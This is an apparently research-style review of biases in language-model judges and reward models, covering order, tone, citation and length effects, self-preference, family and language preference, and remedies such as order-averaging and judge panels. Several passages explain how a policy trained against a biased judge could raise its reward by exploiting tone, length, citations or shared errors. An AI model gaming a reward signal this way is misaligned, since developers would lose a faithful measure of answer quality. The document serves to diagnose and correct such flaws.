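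The experiment includes a second copy of each original prompt because judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical. Lukassen and colleagues define the excess $E$ as the share of verdicts that change under the alteration minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. If 10 percent of verdicts change when the answers swap places and 4 percent change on a repeat, the excess is 6 percentage points.

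This subtraction slightly understates the effect. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that the alteration reverses and $r$ the share that chance reverses. There are only two possible verdicts, so a verdict that both of them reverse ends where it began. If the two act independently, the observed share of changes is $q(1-r) + (1-q)r$, and subtracting $r$ leaves

$$E = q(1-2r)$$

In the example, $q$ is $0.06/0.92$, or about 6.5 percent. The correction matters more for erratic judges, but the excess never overstates the effect as long as random reversals are equally common on altered and repeated prompts. Lukassen and colleagues call a reaction a bias only when the whole 95 percent interval of the excess lies above 5 points.

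The table gives the excess in points. The verdict should change when the reasoning is broken, so the row on broken reasoning gives the share of flaws that the judge missed beyond chance.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
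| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 19 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
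| Broken reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | 14.0 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |

Position bias, the best known of these effects, has shrunk the most. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the first answer by 37 points and GPT-4o by 21, while none of the 2026 judges exceeds 6. The intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach 10 and 9 points, so these two may still have a moderate bias. Claims about what most people prefer also have little effect on the new judges. When told that 90 percent of people preferred the worse answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that popularity does not measure accuracy and chose the better one.

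Tone has a much larger effect, and it has not weakened. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of the median 2026 judge fell from 97 to 30 percent. An angry tone reversed about four verdicts in five. Applying the same tones to the worse answer changed almost nothing, because the judge had already rejected it. Part of this effect may be legitimate. The better answer in these pairs was better only because it was clearer, and an angry rewrite that exclaims "for crying out loud" in the middle of a sum may be less clear. Some rewrites reversed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that they differ in more than tone. Isolating the effect of tone would require rewrites that are as clear as the original answers.

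CALM reported that judges gave more credit to an answer with a citation, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only one of the seven judges that still does. The median 2026 judge tended to choose the answer without the citation. Its accuracy rose from 67 to 89 percent when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 31 percent when it was on the better one. GPT-4-Turbo invented all the citations, including a quotation in which Nelson Mandela comments on a bird leaving its nest. A judge may be right to distrust an answer with an invented citation, and nobody has yet run this test with genuine sources.

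The effect of length has also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured an answer when it was padded, whether it was the better or the worse one. All five judges from 2026 penalise padding on the better answer, even though the prompt tells them to disregard length. Padding that answer lowered their median accuracy from 97 to 85 percent.

Newer judges are therefore not less biased overall. Their mean excess runs from 8.6 to 11.3 points, and only Qwen3.8-27B, at 8.6, falls below GPT-4o's 8.7. This result depends on the choice of tests, though. On CALM's own tests, without the three that Lukassen and colleagues added, most newer judges are slightly less biased than GPT-4o. The rounded figures then average 9.2 points for GPT-4o, 9.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and between 7.1 and 7.9 for the other four.

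For a reward model, the kind of bias matters more than the average bias, because a policy can exploit only biases about features it controls. It controls the tone and length of its answer and whether the answer cites anything, but not the answer's position or the note about what most people prefer. The biases that have faded are mostly ones a policy could not have exploited, while those that remain concern features it controls. These remaining biases have changed direction since 2024, so training a policy against a current judge would encourage shorter, flatter answers without references.

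### Why another audit found more position bias

Three months before this replication, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reported that MiniMax-M2.7, a strong model, still reversed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers changed places. That seems hard to reconcile with an excess of 6 points or less.

Much of the difference comes from the measure. Yang and colleagues counted every reversal and did not subtract those that a repeat of the prompt would have produced. The same raw count for the judges of Lukassen and colleagues looks like this, in percent:

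| Judge | Changed on a swap | Changed on a repeat | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

MiniMax-M2.7 is level with Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the raw count. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a rough guess at its excess. They sampled the same judge several times on each pair and found that the errors of MiniMax models had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.66 to 0.71. If a judge is right with probability $p$, two of its samples disagree on a share $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ of the pairs. If we assume an accuracy of 85 to 90 percent, that share is 5 to 9 percent, so the excess would be about 6 to 9 points. The excess could be higher, because Yang and colleagues sampled at a high temperature,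 which makes a model's output more random.

The two studies also used different data. Yang and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, in which the answer that departs from the instruction often looks better on the surface. Verdicts on such pairs are less certain and therefore easier to reverse. Their judges also varied more in ability. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32 percent of its verdicts, and across all eight judges, the less accurate ones tended to reverse more often (a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and reversals). The two results are compatible because strong judges have a small position bias, but their verdicts on hard pairs still change often enough to matter.

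Some recent judges still show position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts and had almost no overall preference for either position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, found that the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by amounts ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

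That last measure can hide reversals because preferences for the first answer on some questions cancel out preferences for the second on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small experiment with 29 questions in which GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 and the second answer or a tie on 12, which is within the range of chance. But order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was analysed separately. Such effects might be acceptable when a model's judgments are used for ranking, but not when they are used as a reward.

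Audits of length bias disagree for similar reasons. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, generic string of padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges and 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B. *Reliability without Validity* found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but it did not alter the answers. It computed the correlation between verdict and length difference on ordinary pairs, where a longer answer is sometimes more complete and sometimes only wordier. A judge that rewards completeness and penalises padding could have a correlation near zero even if it reacts strongly to both.

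*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effects of added filler and missing content separately. When the longer answer added only filler, three judges preferred it, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. A Claude model slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing real content, every judge chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time. Even the direction of the length bias varies between model families, so developers have to test the particular judge they use.

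### Whether training to judge removes the biases

Training raised accuracy in several of the experiments in the previous section. Its effect on biases is less encouraging.

Lukassen and colleagues also ran their tests on eight typed decision models. Most of these are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed option, here answer A or answer B, without writing any text. They are attractive as a source of reward because the median off-the-shelf judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict. All eight showed a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24 points, and each was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests.

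Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, come from Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing them with Qwen can show what fine-tuning changed. A claimed majority reversed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% of Perplexity Decider's and 27% of Clef's. Clef's weakness depends heavily on the layout of the request. With the same text arranged in two other ways, Clef changed only 7% and 4% of its verdicts, while Perplexity Decider still changed 20% and 21%. Fine-tuning is not the only possible cause, since these models also skip the written explanation in which an off-the-shelf judge can reject the majority's opinion.

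Results for other cues are mixed. Padding the better answer produced an excess of 10 points for Qwen, 6 for Clef and 2 for Perplexity Decider. Clef seems worse than Qwen when the answers are swapped, with an excess of 14 points against 6, but the two models changed nearly the same share of verdicts, 13.9 and 14.8 percent. The excesses differ because Qwen also changed 9 percent of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, while Clef changed none. Clef, the fine-tuned model, is less noisy, and most of its sensitivity to order is systematic.

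Counts of changed verdicts miss some of the cues' effect on the decision models. Under four of the cues, including tone and order, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 percent of the prompts without changing the verdict. If a developer uses that probability as the reward, then by the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, a shift of 0.10 changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{0.1\beta}$, even if the verdict stays the same. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 10$ and 148 at $\beta = 50$.

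Conventional trained reward models have similar faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work to remove them. They also found new biases toward the styles of particular models and toward the order of answers. Order bias can matter only when one input contains several answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to up to twelve biases and found overall rates of 22.2 percent for Qwen3-8B off the shelf, 23.9 percent for Selene-1-Mini, a judge trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and 23.0 percent for a reward model built on Llama 3. These models do not share a base, so small differences between their rates are uninformative, but training to judge has not removed the biases.

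A correction aimed at one known bias can do more than general training. Fein and colleagues adjusted a reward model after training, using a small number of labelled examples to find and suppress the internal signal for a bias. This reduced the targeted biases without lowering the quality of the reward. The method worked for simple biases that a linear adjustment can reach, but other biases persisted.

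### Remedies

The most dependable remedy, used by Lee and colleagues, is to judge each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. For the decision models of Lukassen and colleagues, this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly greater than chance would explain. Averaging removes the bias but gives the judge no new knowledge. If a judge chooses the first answer both times, the average is near one half, and the policy correctly receives almost no extra reward for either answer.

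Judging each pair in both orders requires a second call. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a possible way to avoid some of these calls. A simple linear classifier used the judge's internal activations from assessing a pair in one order to predict whether the verdict would reverse in the other. It did so for all four judges in the experiment, and better than a baseline without access to the activations. If the judge's weights are open, a developer could then repeat only the pairs whose verdicts seem likely to reverse.

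Telling the judge to ignore a cue is easy but does not work reliably. All the judges in the CALM replication were told to ignore order and length, yet GPT-4o reversed many verdicts when the answers were swapped, and the 2026 judges penalised padding. Nobody ran the tests without those instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat. *Judging the Judges* compared several mitigation strategies on MT-Bench, and only two of its 20 combinations of judge and strategy produced a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both gains, of 11.5 and 7.5 percentage points, came from the same strategy. Asking about each criterion separately did not help the decision models much either. About 11 percent of their verdicts changed under the cues either way, because a cue such as a citation shifted the answers on all six criteria together.

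Correcting for length is risky now that some judges favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones. A correction that assumes a bias towards long answers, such as the one used in the length-controlled AlpacaEval leaderboard, could increase the error of a judge that already penalises padding. Benchmarks can overcorrect too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, report that RewardBench restricted its preferred answers to be no longer than the rejected ones, and that the shorter answer is now correct in 59.7 percent of its pairs. A judge could therefore score above chance by favouring the shorter answer.

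Adding more judges has limited benefit. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of votes from Qwen3-1.7B on each LLMBar pair from one to five, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. In the data of Lukassen and colleagues, when one 2026 judge changed its verdict on a prompt, another also changed its verdict 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when the first judge did not. For changes of tone, the figures were 81 and 10 percent, so a panel would mostly confirm the bias where it is strongest.

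Two statistical remedies adjust the judge's scores after it has given them. *A CALLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a group of cases in which the judge's confidence is systematically wrong, such as all pairs in which one answer is much longer. It uses human-labelled pairs to adjust the confidence until, within every such group and at every level of confidence, the judge's stated probability that an answer is better matches the share of people who chose it. On five datasets this reduced the biases and improved predictions. Because the method calibrates the judge to human preference, the judge will favour long answers if the people who labelled the pairs did. The method also learns from a fixed sample of answers, so the adjustment can go stale too.

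*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how much a judge's scores move under irrelevant changes. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that differences caused by bias are unlikely to exceed a chosen limit. With four older judges, the new scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99 percent with the original rankings. This is useful for a leaderboard, where false precision is the danger, but it would do little for a reward. Random noise averages out over thousands of training batches, and compressing all scores by the same factor acts like a heavier KL penalty, so the policy would still move in the same biased direction, but more slowly.

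### When the cue carries information

Some of these cues might deserve attention. If 90 percent of people really prefer an answer, that is evidence in its favour, and an answer from a famous current model is more likely to be good than one from Llama-2-7B. Longer answers are often more complete. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features could reproduce 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that ignored all such features would lose much of the information that predicts people's choices.

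Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the criterion. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, let $y^*(x,c)$ be the correct verdict on a text $x$ under criterion $c$. An edit $T$ is irrelevant only if $y^*(Tx,c) = y^*(x,c)$. Rewriting an answer in a more formal register meets this condition if the criterion is whether its claims fit the evidence, but not if the criterion is whether its tone suits a grieving user. The CALM prompt explicitly tells the judge not to be influenced by order, length or names. It does not mention tone or citations, so a judge that marks down an angry answer to a child's arithmetic question does not violate the prompt.

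This weakens the case against the judges most for tone and citations, the features they react to most strongly. It does not affect the result on order, because an answer's position in the prompt is unrelated to its quality. In training, even an informative cue can become misleading, as length would with the word-counting judge described earlier.

A judge also needs to change its verdict when an edit matters, since one that always returned the same verdict would pass every test that uses irrelevant edits. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested judges on small edits that should change the verdict according to human annotators. One such edit changes the claim that a method "may improve performance" in one river basin to the claim that it improves performance in all basins. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the irrelevant edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of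 the edits that mattered. They detected edits that made a claim broader 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more certain.

The current judges in the CALM replication overlooked few cases of broken reasoning, but the errors in these tests were obvious. One answer, for example, divided a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A policy is more likely to make a smaller change, such as dropping a hedge or overstating a result, and the judges mostly did not change their verdict in response to edits that small.

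## Experiments on whether judges favour text like their own

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above what their quality warrants. It is harder to measure than the biases in the previous section. Researchers can test for those by swapping two answers or padding one while leaving the rest of the prompt alone, but they can't change an answer's author without changing the answer. Self-preference is a particular worry in training when the judge and the policy are the same model or come from the same model family, because the judge would then reward the policy for writing as it already does.

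### Three explanations

A judge may rate its own answers highly because it recognises them. The prompt doesn't normally say who wrote an answer, so the judge would have to infer this from the text. If recognition is the cause, self-preference should be strongest in the judges that are best at identifying their own text, and should disappear when a judge fails to identify its own. Telling a judge that it wrote an answer should also raise the score, whoever the real author is.

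Another possibility is that the judge finds its own answers familiar. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Models mostly write tokens they assign high probability, so their own answers tend to have low perplexity. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour any low-perplexity answer, and should favour its own no more than another model's of equal perplexity.

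Or the judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Developers choose strong models as judges, and strong models write good answers. If the answers are better, people and other judges should also prefer them, and they should match answer keys more often. All three explanations can be partly true of the same judge.

### The evidence for recognition and for perplexity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a linear correlation between how strongly judges preferred their own text and how well they could identify it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) object in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that this work did not compare the judges with human evaluators. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether some of the preference was deserved.

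Wataoka and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to test eight models on pairs that included their own answers. They define the bias as

$$P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{voter picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{voter picks other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with the voter in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5 percent) when the voter preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 118 of 278 cases (42.5 percent) when the voter preferred the other model's answer. The difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models. For three weaker models the difference was negative, meaning they underrated their own answers.

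Noise in the votes could produce a gap this large even if the judge had no bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 97 percent of pairs and voters choose the better answer 90 percent of the time. Voters would then choose GPT-4 in about 88 percent of pairs, as they did. A perfect judge would agree with nearly all the votes for GPT-4 but only 22 percent of the votes for its rivals, because most of those votes would be mistakes. Its bias score would be 0.78. Even if voters were right 95 percent of the time, the score would be 0.63. When one model is much stronger than its opponents, this measure cannot distinguish self-preference from good judgement.

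The perplexity test has less of this problem because it compares judges with people on the same pairs. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of six open models favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and so did later Llama models. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues infer that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text.

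Judges may favour their own answers because they prefer familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity. Nobody has checked this explanation for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. The open model oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity text more than people did but underrated its own answers, so something besides familiarity must have affected its verdicts.

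### Tests with a known answer

An answer key allows a cleaner test, because researchers can look only at answers that are certainly wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models answer questions and then judge one another's answers, and their own, against single criteria. One set of criteria came from IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a particular test. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated the ratio

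$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient towards its own and others' answers gets a ratio near 1. The calculation excludes correct answers, so it doesn't penalise a judge for preferring its own answers when they are correct.

The table gives the results on LiveCodeBench for the largest model of each family. The last column shows the ratio for the same model's programs when all five models decide by majority vote.

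| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Ratio | Ratio with a panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, judged 97 percent of all tests correctly but passed more than a third of its own broken programs. Its ratio of 20 is high partly because it hardly ever passed another model's broken program. Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1 on this benchmark. On IFEval, eleven judges had a ratio above 1, but only two reliably so, and the larger of those two ratios was 1.30.

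A strong model's mistakes may be subtler and so harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times more likely to pass its own program. They also grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups they report and 7 in the next. The easiest group was the only one in which it passed none of its own failures.

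These checks do not rule out a cause unrelated to style. If GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes the wrong program, it may then approve that program because it misreads the problem again. It would catch other models' errors more easily because they come from misreadings it does not share. In a reward model, this is as harmful as a preference for its own style, because a policy related to the judge would make mistakes the judge misses, and training would reinforce them.

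Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference in nine open-weight judges. For each judge, they sorted all the answers into quartiles by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quartile. In the lowest quartile, where most of a judge's own answers fell, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.61), so familiarity does not seem to explain all the self-preference on code. On IFEval the ratio was 0.94, so no self-preference remained. Quartiles are a coarse control, though, because a judge's own answers may still be the most familiar ones within a quartile.

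Recognition separated the cases better. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified its own program as its own and 0.72 when it did not. On IFEval the two figures were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. The result on code supports Panickssery and colleagues, but causation could also run the other way, since a model that judges a program correct may be more likely to identify it as its own.

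More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84 percent of the IFEval criteria correctly at its default setting and 92 percent with explicit reasoning at any level of effort, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The intervals overlap, so the rise is uncertain. The form of the question mattered more, with self-preference on IFEval much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria or gave a score.

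Some of the preference that earlier studies measured disappears once the correctness of the answers is taken into account. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models favour themselves more but that much of this preference reflects better answers, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour their own answer even when it was objectively worse. Pombal and colleagues measured this harmful bias, which is clear on code and faint on simple instructions.

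Because subjective tasks have no answer key, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Six of the twelve judges were more lenient toward their own answers than toward others', and four were stricter. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

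### Blind ratings and authorship labels

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the experiment by having models choose story elements from a fixed list. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 of 200 elements, such as events and characters, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

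Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, had the largest gap at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model that adjusted for each selector's quality and each judge's severity. The average self-preference was then 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 after they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same two scores.

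Individual judges can have large biases even when the average is zero, and a developer who uses a single judge as a reward gets that judge's bias. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points. Even at the lower figure, about a third of judges would overrate or underrate their own work by more than 0.41 points if the effects follow a normal distribution around zero.

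The result is compatible with the findings on code, because a list of story elements contains no prose for a judge to recognise and no false step for it to repeat. The experiment shows that judges don't generally favour their own choices, but it provides little evidence on whether they favour their own writing. According to Chae and colleagues, another 2026 paper, by Roytburg and colleagues, attributes almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. This would fit the large effect on LiveCodeBench, where many failures are hard to see, better than a liking for familiar phrasing does.

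To test the effect of labels, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally in the blind test and told it that each was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label was correct half of the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, while the real author made a difference of only 0.02. The effect of real authorship had to be small because the judge had given the paired selections almost equal blind scores. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but some raised the scores of selections labelled as their own while others lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

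In a second test, the judges rated research proposals from 1 to 10 after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. An ordinary reward prompt contains no such label, but the context may still show who wrote an answer if the judge grades a draft from earlier in the same conversation. Developers who have a model criticise and improve its own work should remove that information.

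### Relatives, trainees and human authors

If familiarity or shared errors cause self-preference, a judge should also favour related models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times more likely to pass a failed solution from gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI, than one from an unrelated model.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied this family preference on open-ended questions with four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, 9,312 comparisons in all, and no judge saw its own answers. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$. Awuni and colleagues split it into

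$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_j$ belongs to the judge, $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that this particular judge gives to this particular family. Family preference is $\gamma_{ff}$. The obvious way to measure it is to ask whether Qwen supports Qwen's answers more than it supports other families' answers. Because the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero for each judge, this comparison gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which includes the strength of Qwen's answers. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased (0.160) and Yi, the weakest, look neutral (−0.004).

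Awuni and colleagues instead asked whether Qwen's answers get more support from Qwen than from the other judges. The strength of the answers is the same on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels, leaving $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. By this measure, judges from all four families favoured answers from related models, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality using blind human verdicts, although the human raters agreed with each other on only two thirds of the items.

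Familiarity accounts statistically for much of this family preference. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues included perplexity in their regression, the coefficient for family fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, leaving a smaller family preference. They warn against reading the 61 percent as the share that familiarity causes, since something else might make an answer both more predictable to the judge and rated higher by it.

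A judge can also favour models that learned from it, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call preference leakage in a paper of that name. As Pombal and colleagues summarise it, judges favoured models trained on synthetic data that the judges had generated. The same situation can easily arise in post-training, where a developer may use one strong model to write the sample answers for instruction tuning and later to judge the policy. The policy would then start with a style the judge already favours, and higher rewards would partly measure how well it imitates that style.

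If judges find machine text more predictable, the same reasoning implies that they would prefer it to human text. The experiments above can't confirm this because they compare models only with other models. Labelling text by author seems to have the opposite effect. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked supposed authors from expert to human to language model, with unknown authors last. A judge might therefore favour machine prose in a blind test but give more credit to text labelled as human-written.

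### English and other languages

Languages offer another way to test familiarity, because models have seen far more English than Swahili. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. They showed seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, and measured

$$\text{accuracy when the correct answer is in English} - \text{accuracy when it is in the other language}$$

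This difference is zero for a judge that ignores language. A positive value is an unjustified bias toward English, since the answers have the same content in both cases.

Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but results varied more when it was in the other language. In that case, Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained as a judge, almost always favoured the language of the question. A policy trained against a judge like Aya could earn more reward by answering in English when the user had written in another language.

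Perplexity explains only a little of this. Its correlation with the judge's preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, so a straight-line relation accounts for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B favoured an English answer more strongly over a Chinese one than over another English one. Judges were also less accurate when both answers were in the same non-English language than when both were in English. They did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models were close to guessing, so the reward in those languages would be mostly noise, whatever its bias.

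### What a panel of judges can fix

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different model families. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) argued that a diverse panel can outperform a single large judge and reduce the effect of any one model's bias. A panel should work best against biases that only one member has, such as self-preference, because the other members can outvote that member.

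The last column of the LiveCodeBench table partly supports this. Taking the majority verdict of five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4, and reduced it for three of the other four models. But the panel was still four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, and on IFEval it produced no reliable reduction for any of the five. Some errors must be common to several judges. Pombal and colleagues confirmed this with tests that every model had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". The judges agreed on which of these failures to pass more than chance would predict.

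A short calculation shows how much correlated errors cost. Suppose that $n$ judges make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two judges' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

With $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

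$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Nine judges whose errors correlate at $r = 0.44$ are equivalent to $m = 9/4.52$, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2.3 here. The title of Kohli's (2026) paper on evaluation panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes this problem.

Asking one judge several times is even worse. In their jury experiment, Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated samples from Qwen3 judges. By the formula, five such votes are worth less than 1.1 independent votes. For the MiniMax judges, with correlations around 0.7, five votes are worth about 1.3.

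Yang and colleagues also modelled how correlation between votes affects a majority vote. They let the judge's chance of being right vary between pairs of answers, drawing it from a beta distribution whose spread depends on the correlation. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time, the majority of five independent votes is correct 94 percent of the time, but at a correlation of 0.7 the model gives 81 percent. On LLMBar, predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and 0.8 when they allowed for correlation.

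Independent votes can also lower accuracy, because voting helps only when the judges are right more often than not. This isn't guaranteed on pairs designed to mislead judges. The small Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46.3 percent of LLMBar pairs, so taking the majority of five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43 percent.

Mixing model families on a panel does not make the judges independent, as the previous section showed, and the panel's composition also affects the verdict. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across the four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and the winner changed in 18.5 percent of comparisons.

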